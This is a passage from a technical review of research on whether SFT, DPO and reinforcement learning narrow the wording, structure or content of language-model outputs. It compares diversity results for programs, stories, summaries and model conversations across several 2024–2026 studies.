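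| DPO to RL | 0.10* | −0.14* | −0.60 | −0.78 |

The main evidence for this view is that preference-tuned models show lower lexical and syntactic diversity than base models but higher effective semantic diversity. The programs they generate share more text and structure, but a batch of 32 contains more distinct working behaviours.

SFT alone raises effective semantic diversity by about as much as preference tuning does (1.36 against 1.29, both measured from the base model), with no significant change in diversity of form. Diversity of form falls when developers add preference tuning. With DPO on top of SFT, both measures of form fall and the change in content isn't significant. This result is the closest to the invented model A, which kept its eight activities but lost its variety of phrasing.

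Much of the rise in effective semantic diversity comes from the rise in valid programs, since the measure gives no credit for invalid ones. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more often than the SFT models did. The rise in content diversity therefore means that a user who draws 32 programs gets more different usable ones, not that the tuned model can produce a wider range of solutions.

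Each data point behind the effect sizes is one model with one prompt, averaged over the 108 tasks, so the denominator of d is the spread among models and prompts. A large d shows that two groups of models separate cleanly. It is a poor measure of how much variety a user would lose, because a tiny difference produces a large d if the models within each group score almost alike. The effects also can't be added from stage to stage, since each row involves a different set of models.

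The researchers tested significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the increases with the decreases. Only nine pairs compare SFT with RL. The smallest two-sided p-value that nine pairs can produce is 2/2⁹, or 0.0039, and the researchers report 0.004 for this comparison on every measure in the table, so all nine pairs must have moved in the same direction on each measure. This is strong evidence, but only about one training recipe, because the pairs come from three RL models, all Tülu 3 or 3.1, each with three prompts.

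Larger models produced somewhat more valid programs than smaller ones (d = 0.20) and had somewhat higher effective semantic diversity (0.26), but their lexical and syntactic diversity did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that tuning reduces diversity of form simply because it improves the programs. However, the effects of size are much smaller than those of tuning, so a small drop in lexical or syntactic diversity could have gone unnoticed.

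Another possible weakness is that a model could score well on semantic diversity just by varying the format of its output. The comparison of results takes the data type into account, so a program that returns the number 3 and one that returns the text "3" count as having different meanings. To rule this out, Shypula and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that accepted only programs returning a list of integers with fewer than 1,000 entries. Preference-tuned models still had higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models (d = 1.04), and lower syntactic (−0.95) and lexical (−0.60) diversity. When they compared base models with all tuned models, SFT included, the lexical effect was −0.16, which was not significant, compared with −0.47 in the main experiment. The syntactic loss was more robust, at −0.88.

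### What happened to the stories

The same researchers had the models write stories from 100 prompts and used a language model to judge the stories' quality and overlap. This time, lexical diversity rose rather than fell from base to preference-tuned models (d = 1.34), while diversity as measured by the judge, before weighting for quality, fell steeply (d = −4.58).

The raw scores for the Llama 3.1 8B family from the bare prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how large these changes are.

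| Model | Judged quality | Lexical diversity | Judged diversity, unweighted | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 32.2 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 58.6 | 98.5 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 88.8 | 98.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B (PPO) | 90.7 | 99.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B (GRPO) | 90.6 | 98.9 | 24.2 | 17.8 |

The judged diversity of the stories falls by almost two thirds from the base model to Tülu 3 8B. Effective semantic diversity nearly doubles, because the judge rated the tuned model's stories far higher and the measure multiplies difference by quality. The whole increase occurs during SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then raise quality a great deal but cut judged diversity by more than half, so effective semantic diversity stays roughly the same.

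Despite its large effect size, the rise in lexical diversity is only 2.7 points, and it occurs near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to differ. Most of it also disappears with a different prompt. Adding two worked examples raises the base model's lexical score from 96.4 to 98.7, and Tülu 3 8B scores 98.9 with the same examples, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Judged diversity still falls from 71.1 to 33.1 with the two examples.

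Taken at face value and without the credit for quality, the stories show nearly the opposite of wording narrowing more than content, since their wording is as varied as before but their themes and plots are much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues' phrase "semantic, not lexical" would describe this pattern rather well.

Shypula and colleagues found much the same in three smaller experiments on creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, with ten prompts each. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, rated the quality of the creative writing on six criteria, including plot, originality and relevance to the prompt. The table compares base models with all tuned models, again as Cohen's d.

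| Task | Lexical diversity | Judged diversity, unweighted | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.30 | −3.21 | 0.80 |
| Argumentative writing | 0.16 | −3.07 | 0.86 |
| Brainstorming | 1.20 | −3.16 | 1.05 |

The researchers concluded that these tasks gave little to no evidence of a collapse in wording. In brainstorming, the task most like asking for weekend ideas, preference tuning did not clearly increase effective semantic diversity beyond what SFT had achieved. The gap was 0.15 and not significant. On a stricter version of the score, which counts a pair only if quality and difference both pass a threshold, the gap was −0.02.

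### Does reinforcement learning beat SFT on stories?

In their summary table for stories, Shypula and colleagues place RL above SFT in effective semantic diversity, as they do for programs. The raw scores don't support this ranking. Across the nine pairs of SFT and RL models that share a base model and a prompt, the SFT models average 19.4 and the RL models 18.7, and the RL model scores higher in only four pairs.

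Most of the gap comes from the 70B pair with the bare prompt, where the SFT model scores 22.8 and its RL counterpart 16.0. Without that pair, the two groups are practically equal. The small creative-writing experiment puts RL ahead (d = 0.99), but the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.074). The two methods are best treated as tied on stories, whereas RL won all nine comparisons on programs. On unweighted judged diversity, however, the SFT models average much higher than the RL models, 57 to 27.

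The raw scores also differ by developer, which the pooled effect sizes don't show. The preference-tuned Tülu models have higher effective semantic diversity than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons, counting each tuned model with each prompt separately. For Meta's Chat and Instruct models, the score is higher in only 2 of 12. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scores 6.0 with the bare prompt, compared with 9.9 for its base model.

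The reason seems to be quality. With the bare prompt, the judge gave that Instruct model's stories 37 out of 100 for quality and the base model's 32. With two examples, the scores were 24 and 29. It would be surprising if Meta's tuning had left the model no better at writing stories than the base model. The prompts may have suited Meta's models badly, in which case their low scores reflect the set-up more than the tuning. Either way, the claim that preference tuning raises effective semantic diversity on stories depends on the results from the Tülu models. Unweighted judged diversity, by contrast, fell in all 33 comparisons across both developers.

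### How the claim changed

Shypula and colleagues described their result differently in two 2025 abstracts. In the abstract of *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, they wrote that preference tuning reduces syntactic and lexical diversity but "can increase" semantic diversity. In the workshop abstract of the main paper, they wrote that it reduces syntactic diversity "while preserving semantic diversity", and presented this as a distinction between form and content that traditional measures often miss.

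The abstract of the version revised in February 2026 no longer contains that sentence. It reports that preference-tuned models often show lower diversity on measures that ignore quality, and higher effective semantic diversity than SFT or base models. The contrast is now between measures that ignore quality and measures that count it, rather than between form and content.

The revised statement fits the evidence better. "Form narrows, content is preserved" would be wrong for stories, where a measure of content that ignores quality fell sharply and a measure of wording rose. The revised statement holds for programs. On stories, only the Tülu models support it, and only when compared with base models, because their SFT versions score about as high. It is also a weaker claim about wording and content, because it no longer attributes the loss to either one. Anyone who cites the paper for the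 idea that tuning narrows form and preserves content is relying on the workshop abstract.

### What the view claims about style

The claim about form is strongest for programs, where "form" means only structure. The syntactic measure ignores comments and variable names, which are much of what a programmer would call style. Two programs that sort a list by different methods therefore differ in form but not in meaning.

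Other researchers draw the line between wording and content differently. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* proposes measuring the diversity of code by the number of different algorithms among a model's solutions, with a language model grouping the programs. By that measure, two sorting methods differ in content, so some of the loss of syntactic diversity that Shypula and colleagues found could be a loss of ways to solve a problem. A student who wants to see several approaches would care about that loss, while someone generating test data might not.

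For prose, the view is much narrower than its name suggests. The story experiments included a lexical measure but did not assess sentence structure, tone or voice. A model could give every story the same wistful narrator and the same closing image and still have a lexical score near 99, as long as few four-word sequences recurred. The experiments on programs and stories therefore neither confirm nor contradict the common complaint that tuned models all write in the same style. That complaint may well be right, and it would fit Lambert's description of preference tuning as largely a matter of style.

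## The view that content narrows while wording stays varied

Karouzos and colleagues make the fullest case that tuning narrows content but not wording. Shypula and colleagues had earlier found that pattern in stories but not in programs. Karouzos and colleagues found it in Olmo 3 on average across 15 tasks, and they write that tuned models "use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express semantically identical content". The invented model B, with its many phrasings for hiking, fits that description.

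The averages and the story results support the claim. But wording also narrowed on five of the 15 tasks, and in one of the two main lines of training, nearly all the loss of content came before preference tuning began.

### One base model, three lines of training

The study covers 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at some point in its training), each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other twelve descend from it along three lines:

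- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs came next, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
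- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO. Each checkpoint is the base model after reinforcement learning on one type of reward, such as a reward for mathematics or for code.

The tasks include summaries, programs, mathematics, instructions, stories and conversations on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues usually used 500 prompts per task and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

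Averaged over the tasks, embedding distance falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 samples amount to fewer than two effectively different answers. EAD, however, rises from an average of 0.42 across tasks in the base model to 0.58 in each of the final models.

The contrast is sharpest on stories. Think's EAD rises from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance falls from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories drops from 6.9 to 2.6. The low starting EAD suggests that the base model repeats itself a lot, so part of the rise probably reflects less repetition. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found a substantial drop in content diversity on stories using the entropy of content labels, so the evidence for this loss doesn't depend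 on embedding distance alone.

Shypula and colleagues interpreted much the same pattern more favorably. They suggested that preference-tuned models may have a stylistic advantage in creative writing because their word choice varies more. Karouzos and colleagues treat the varied wording as superficial because the range of stories has collapsed, but both interpretations can be right.

### Tasks on which wording narrowed too

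Karouzos and colleagues write that EAD "remains stable or increases" as content narrows, but in their scores for each task, it falls on five of the 15, the same five in both Think and Instruct. This table lists four of the ten tasks on which EAD rose, followed by the five on which it fell.

| Task | EAD: base | Think | Instruct | Embedding distance: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
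| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Summaries of forum posts (TL;DR) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
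| Algebra (MATH-Algebra) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Some of these falls in EAD are small, such as Instruct's 0.02 on HumanEval, but Think's EAD falls by more than a quarter on both mathematics tasks, as does Instruct's on XSum. Embedding distance falls by more than half in both models on the same five tasks. That doesn't prove that content narrowed more than wording, because the two measures have different minimums. Sixteen copies of one answer have an embedding distance of 0 but an EAD above 0, because even a single answer contains different words.

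A likely reason for the five exceptions is that these tasks leave little room for rewording. A very short summary has few words to vary, and a correct solution or program has to contain certain steps. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because CRUXEval questions also have one right answer, and EAD rose there.

On code, Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning made programs more alike in wording and structure and lowered a score based on embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found lower EAD and lower embedding distance on both program-writing tasks, and more similar structure among the MBPP programs that pass the tests. On stories, both studies found more varied wording and less varied content. The two papers therefore agree on each kind of task wherever they used similar measures, although readers might cite them for opposite conclusions.

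Unlike the open-ended tasks that Shypula and colleagues used, HumanEval and MBPP state a goal, so all correct programs for a prompt should do the same thing. Any embedding distance between two correct programs then reflects how they implement the function, and the rest of the distance comes from errors. The falls in embedding distance on these programs are therefore poor evidence that tuning reduced the variety of content, and they don't contradict the finding that tuned models wrote more programs with different working behaviours.

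The sampling settings also affect the result. The recommended settings for the base model are a temperature of 1.0 and sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. At those settings, its average EAD is 0.51 instead of 0.42, and its average embedding distance is 0.37 instead of 0.32. From this baseline, the rise in EAD to 0.58 is only about half as large, while the fall in embedding distance is slightly larger. The evidence that content narrows is therefore more robust. Wording stays varied on average at either setting, but the finding that it becomes more varied depends partly on how the researchers sampled the base model.

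### Which stage of training narrows content

The per-task scores give these averages for each stage:

| Stage | Think: embedding distance | Think: EAD | Instruct: embedding distance | Instruct: EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| After DPO | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

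Karouzos and colleagues express each loss as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance on that task, then average over tasks. By this measure, SFT reduces the distance by 62% in Think and 38% in Instruct, and DPO reduces it by a further 4 percentage points in Think and 23 in Instruct.

The 38% figure needs careful interpretation because Instruct's SFT began where Think's ended. Embedding distance had already fallen to 0.12 at that point, and it rose to 0.19 during the second round of SFT. The researchers suggest that the wider range of sources restored some variety, and they advise developers who value diversity not to take example answers from only one or two models. This advice is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting point and in whether the examples include reasoning. A direct test would train the same base model twice, changing only the number of sources.

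The results are also less consistent than they describe. They write that Think loses more than Instruct at SFT "uniformly across all 15 tasks", but their breakdown by task shows Instruct losing more on IFEval, which tests instructions about format (51% against 45%), and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users (61% against 52%). The two tie on HumanEval. They also place Instruct's collapse at DPO, although Instruct loses more at SFT on average. It loses more at DPO on only six tasks, including CRUXEval, where it loses 9% at SFT and 63% at DPO.

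DPO removed less distance from Think than from Instruct partly because Think had less left after SFT. But DPO also had a proportionally stronger effect on Instruct, removing about 38% of the average distance that remained after SFT, compared with about 14% in Think. The two models' preference pairs also differed, with Instruct's including multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

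The two lines differ in how much their content narrows after SFT. Think's average embedding distance barely changes between the end of SFT and the final model, from 0.120 to 0.117. Instruct's falls from 0.19 to 0.11 while its EAD rises from 0.56 to 0.58, which is the study's clearest evidence that preference tuning itself can narrow content and leave wording varied. Almost all of Think's drop in embedding distance happens during SFT. However, the example answers for SFT came from models that had already gone through post-training, so Think may have inherited a narrowness that preference tuning had caused in those models. The study can't separate that possibility from an effect of SFT itself.

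#### What reinforcement learning added

In Think's last stage, the direction reverses. EAD falls on 12 of the 15 tasks, so the wording becomes more uniform, while embedding distance rises on 13, so the content becomes slightly more varied. Four of the 13 rises are 0.002 or less, and the average only returns to where it stood after SFT. Wording therefore narrows at this stage and content doesn't, even though people are likely to cite the study for the opposite pattern.

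The same kind of reinforcement learning lowered both averages in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues propose that Think's variety was already at its minimum, which left the model room to explore, while Instruct still had variety to lose. The GSM8K results fit this explanation, since DPO restored 21% of the base model's embedding distance in Instruct and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance on average, so reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't have to narrow content much. But these models also improved far less than Think. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a language model judge rated their stories about the same as the base model's. A model that has changed little would probably keep most of its variety.

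#### Does writing out the reasoning matter?

The Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty block of reasoning, which made them answer without reasoning first. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the collapse lies in the models' weights.

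Their scores support that conclusion about the weights for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, the final Think model's embedding distance doubles from 0.16 to 0.32 when it answers without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rises from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model, and on XSum from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also become much worse, so some of the regained variety probably comes from bad summaries. Without a separate check of the good ones, the conclusion is too strong for these three tasks.

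#### Stages in other model families

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on open-ended questions and found that outputs were already very similar after SFT. This agrees with the results for Think.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead names DPO as the main cause, based on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and the two stages of tuning that turned it into Zephyr. The experiment drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by how much they overlap. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so each stage lowered it by about the same amount. The case against DPO rests on the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group, which was 0% for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after SFT and 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. Such small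 counts are weak evidence for singling out DPO, and grouping by overlap may pick up shared words more than shared meaning.

In the Tülu 3 stories that Shypula and colleagues scored, judged diversity fell by about 10 points out of 100 at SFT and by about 30 at DPO, which suggests that DPO was the main cause there. No single stage seems to be responsible in every model family, and the example answers used for SFT may plausibly explain the difference between families.

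### One story retold, or different stories?

The NLI scores for stories don't fit the description "semantically identical content" well. Sixteen retellings of the same story should score well below 1, the score for logically unrelated answers, but the base model scores 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02.

On other tasks, the measure does fall when answers converge. On GSM8K it drops from 1.08 in the base model to 0.70 in Think and 0.73 in Instruct, and on XSum it drops from 1.09 to 0.89 in Think and 0.72 in Instruct. Averaged over the 12 tasks without code, it falls from 1.03 to 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct, much less than the drop of about two thirds in embedding distance. On four of those tasks, Think scores higher than the base model.

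The story results make sense if the tuned models' stories share a premise, mood and theme but differ in what happens. Sixteen stories written from a prompt about a lighthouse could all feature a lonely keeper and a strange light at sea, which would place them close together in the embedding space. But if the keeper drowns in one, sails away in another and is a ghost in a third, the stories also contradict one another. Whether their content has collapsed depends on how finely one distinguishes meanings, since different plots from the same premise would satisfy some readers but not those who want a fresh premise.

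The NLI scores aren't conclusive either. The scoring matches sentences by position, so two stories that describe the same events at different paces can look unrelated. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that two stories differ. A score clearly above 1 is better evidence because it requires actual contradictions, but Instruct's 1.02 is barely above 1.

On PRISM, Think scores 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether Think's contradictions come from a real range of positions or from incoherence. They also caution that a model could lose particular viewpoints while its answers keep a wide statistical spread, or keep the most important viewpoints even if the spread is narrow. None of their four measures identifies which views have disappeared.

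### Tasks in which phrasing hardly matters

Another way to look for a loss of content is to choose tasks where wording plays no role. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) did this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using two experiments that psychologists had already run on people. In one, a model gives the six-digit code for the colour it most associates with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, it answers questions like whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, replying with just one of the two names.

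The researchers wanted to know whether a model can stand in for a population of people who think differently. For the colour task they simulated 150 people, asked each for a colour twice for each of 199 words, and compared two distances:

- internal variability, the distance between one simulated person's two choices
- population variability, the average distance between different people's choices

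Internal variability and population variability are both measured by how different the colours look to a human eye. If half the population always associates a word with red and the other half always with blue, internal variability is 0 and population variability is large. The diversity score is the average gap between the two measures, divided by √2. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by a further 0.495 on average (p < 0.001).

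For the similarity task, a clustering model estimated the probability that a simulated population holds more than one concept of an item such as a finch. In people, this probability is 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the simulated populations' probability by 0.079 on average, again with p < 0.001. The Gemma models were the main exception in both tasks, though in the colour task only when the researchers varied the temperature.

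These results support the view that preference tuning can narrow content, because a colour code has no style. But the effect on colours looks small. If the coefficient is in the same units as the diversity score, it is about 3% of the human value, and the gap between any model and people is far larger than the gap between tuned and untuned models. The effect on similarity judgements is larger relative to the human figures.

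The experiments also don't compare tuned models with base models. Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs, and in four of them the less tuned model had already gone through instruction tuning or a similar stage. The fifth paired the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, but the researchers had to drop the base model from both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. The remaining results help separate the effects of preference tuning from those of other fine-tuning, but they can't show how much content post-training removes in total.

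Some of the paired models also differ in more than preference tuning. Zephyr, for example, went through its own SFT, and the study compared it with Mistral's Instruct model, which was tuned separately. The comparison of Tülu 2 before and after DPO isolates preference tuning better, but only the similarity results can be compared, because the version without DPO gave too many invalid colours.

In the similarity task, two randomly chosen people agree about half the time, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. The models' answers therefore varied plenty, but the simulated people didn't form groups that consistently shared one concept and differed from other groups. A simple measure of entropy over the answers might have found no shortage of variety. "Conceptual diversity" in this work therefore means variation that looks like the differences between people who hold different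 ideas, rather than random noise, so it isn't quite the same as the H(S) of a single prompt.

### Models in conversation

Models that talk to one another can also keep varying their words while their content converges. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept adding new words throughout, yet the embedding of their later conversation stayed close to that of the first ten rounds, at an average distance of 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than model conversations on the same topics.

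A running total of different words can never fall, so its growth is weaker evidence of varied wording than a rise in EAD would be. The temperature experiments provide stronger evidence. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, while the distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The study does not compare models before and after tuning. Its main models had all gone through post-training, and the two added "uncensored" models were not base models but further fine-tuned versions that refused less often. The convergence also appeared in those two, and when a single model conversed only with itself, so it may have more to do with a model reading its own earlier output than with preference tuning.

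## The view that wording and content narrow together

The simplest view is that preference tuning narrows wording and content together. Tuning makes some answers more probable and the rest less so, which leaves the model producing a narrower range of texts. Its samples should then be more alike in words, structure and meaning, and every measure of diversity should fall.

The entropy split supports only part of this argument. Total entropy can fall when only one of wording and content narrows, so experiments are needed to show whether both do. In summaries, both usually narrow, at least when researchers compare a preference-tuned model with its SFT version. In fiction, there is good evidence that style narrows but much weaker evidence that content does.

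### Summaries before and after PPO

Kirk and colleagues are usually cited for this view. Earlier studies had found less varied outputs after reinforcement learning, but they measured diversity with self-BLEU, which counts only shared n-grams. Kirk and colleagues added embedding distance and NLI diversity.

The study trained LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries. A reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and PPO then tuned the SFT model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

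For a given post, the PPO model's summaries had much lower EAD and embedding distance than the SFT model's, but NLI diversity was about 0.90 for both.

The researchers repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of base models, and gave exact scores. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Measure and model size | Per prompt: SFT | Per prompt: PPO | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: PPO |
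|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| EAD, 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance, 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Embedding distance, 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI diversity, 125 million | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NLI diversity, 6.7 billion | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

(The NLI scores must use a different scale from the formula given earlier, which can't go below 0. Lower still means more entailment and less contradiction.)

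All three measures fell per prompt at every model size. Sixteen identical summaries with no repeated words would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so a score of 0.07 suggests that the largest PPO model wrote nearly the same summary sixteen times. In that case, both wording and content collapsed, because repeating a summary also repeats its content. The LLaMA model kept much more variety, so its results are less informative about how much of the loss was in wording and how much was in content.

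The largest OPT model lost no diversity across prompts on any measure. Kirk and colleagues write that PPO models have consistently lower embedding distance across prompts, but that holds only for the four smaller sizes. They also found a small drop with LLaMA, which they present as the first rigorous evidence that this training makes answers alike even when the prompts differ. That evidence is weak compared with the per-prompt results.

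An experiment with the penalty for moving away from the SFT model complicates the idea that tuning simply concentrates probability. The formula for the best attainable result of reinforcement learning implies that a heavier penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Kirk and colleagues tried four penalties from 0.01 to 1 and found that heavier ones instead lowered per-prompt diversity and generally made the summaries worse too. Real training runs evidently don't follow the formula closely enough for it to predict how much variety they will lose.

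The effect also didn't show up on a second task. In initial experiments with models tuned to follow general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and PPO. They suspected their measures were at fault, because the measures suit short outputs and PPO models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores. They may be right, but the best-known evidence for a general narrowing still comes from short summaries.

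### Five methods of preference tuning

Karouzos and colleagues, in their paper on domain shift, used much the same procedure to compare PPO with four other methods. One of them, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit summaries and preferences, then measured the diversity of its summaries of news articles, which it had not been tuned on.

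| Training on Reddit data | EAD | Embedding distance | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 |

All five methods lowered both EAD, which the paper calls syntactic, and embedding distance. PPO lowered both the most. GRPO lowered EAD more than DPO did, but it lowered embedding distance much less. If both scores reflected a single loss of variety, the methods should rank in the same order on each.

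NLI diversity barely changed except with DPO and ORPO. This is weak evidence that content survived, because the measure hardly changes even when the loss is severe. In another part of the experiment, training on a larger model's summaries cut embedding distance to 0.07, but NLI diversity was still 0.88. This is probably because the measure compares sentences drawn from anywhere in the set. Two sentences from different parts of a summary usually neither entail nor contradict each other, so even near-identical summaries contain many unrelated pairs.

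#### The effect of the SFT data

The pattern depends on the examples used for SFT. When Karouzos and colleagues used news summaries for SFT and then tuned on Reddit preferences, the differences between methods nearly disappeared. Across SFT and all five methods, EAD was between 0.75 and 0.77, embedding distance was 0.30 or 0.31, and NLI diversity was 1.10.

SFT on news summaries had already reduced the model's variety before preference tuning. It lowered embedding distance to 0.30, below the scores that GRPO, KTO and ORPO reached without this adaptation. DPO also seems to have changed the adapted model little. A language model judge preferred the adapted SFT model's news summaries to the reference summaries 54.9% of the time, and DPO raised this only to 56.8%. Without the adaptation, DPO had raised it from 36.1% to 58.1%. This explanation fits GRPO less well, since GRPO raised the adapted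 model's rate to 63.1% with almost no loss of diversity.

With a mixture of Reddit and news summaries at the SFT stage, the methods split into two groups:

| Training | EAD | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the mixture | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Then PPO | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Then DPO | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Then GRPO | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Then KTO | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Then ORPO | 0.77 | 0.31 |

PPO and DPO again narrowed both wording and content. GRPO, KTO and ORPO lowered EAD about as much as PPO did but didn't change embedding distance, as the first view predicts. So the same base model, task and measures can support either view, depending on the SFT data and the tuning method.

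The broadest collapse in diversity came during SFT, before any preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write news summaries and used them as SFT examples. EAD fell to 0.51, embedding distance to 0.07 and NLI diversity to 0.88. DPO, KTO and ORPO on preferences built from the same summaries left these scores almost unchanged, while PPO and GRPO raised all three, bringing embedding distance back up to 0.22 and 0.25.

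After DPO on this data, the student model used its teacher's frame to summarise unrelated articles, beginning with "The article discusses". An exact search found such phrases in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of those written by people. This fits the suspicion that Olmo 3's Think model inherited some of its narrowness from the models that wrote its SFT examples.

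#### Why Olmo 3 showed a different pattern

In the later study of Olmo 3, the EAD of Reddit summaries more than doubled from the base model to Think, whereas both experiments above start from SFT. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which lowers their EAD, and SFT largely removes this repetition. A study that starts from the base model is therefore more likely to find that wording became more varied.

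The starting point can't explain everything, though, because applying DPO after SFT also raised Olmo 3's average EAD. It could matter that the Olmo models were trained on many tasks rather than one, or that the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

### Theme, emotion and style in fiction

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models through the stages of post-training. They used 3,353 human stories: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a set of writing workshops and 100 from a public website. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences and had every model write five continuations from each point.

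The researchers scored three aspects of the continuations:

- **Theme.** They measured the embedding distance between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another scores high, and one that moves in equal steps scores low.
- **Emotion.** A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers grouped into families such as conflict, surprise and curiosity, and neutral.
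- **Style.** An embedding model trained to ignore content turned each sentence into a vector, and the researchers measured how widely the average vectors of the continuations spread.

These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
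| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance among five samples (base = 1) | n/a | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Only the last row reports per-prompt diversity, and its result is the clearest. Style variance among the five samples fell by more than half from SFT to DPO. Both models had the same instructions and sampling settings and wrote continuations of similar length, so preference tuning is the likely cause. The result suggests that tuned models can lose variety of style even if they still produce many different n-grams.

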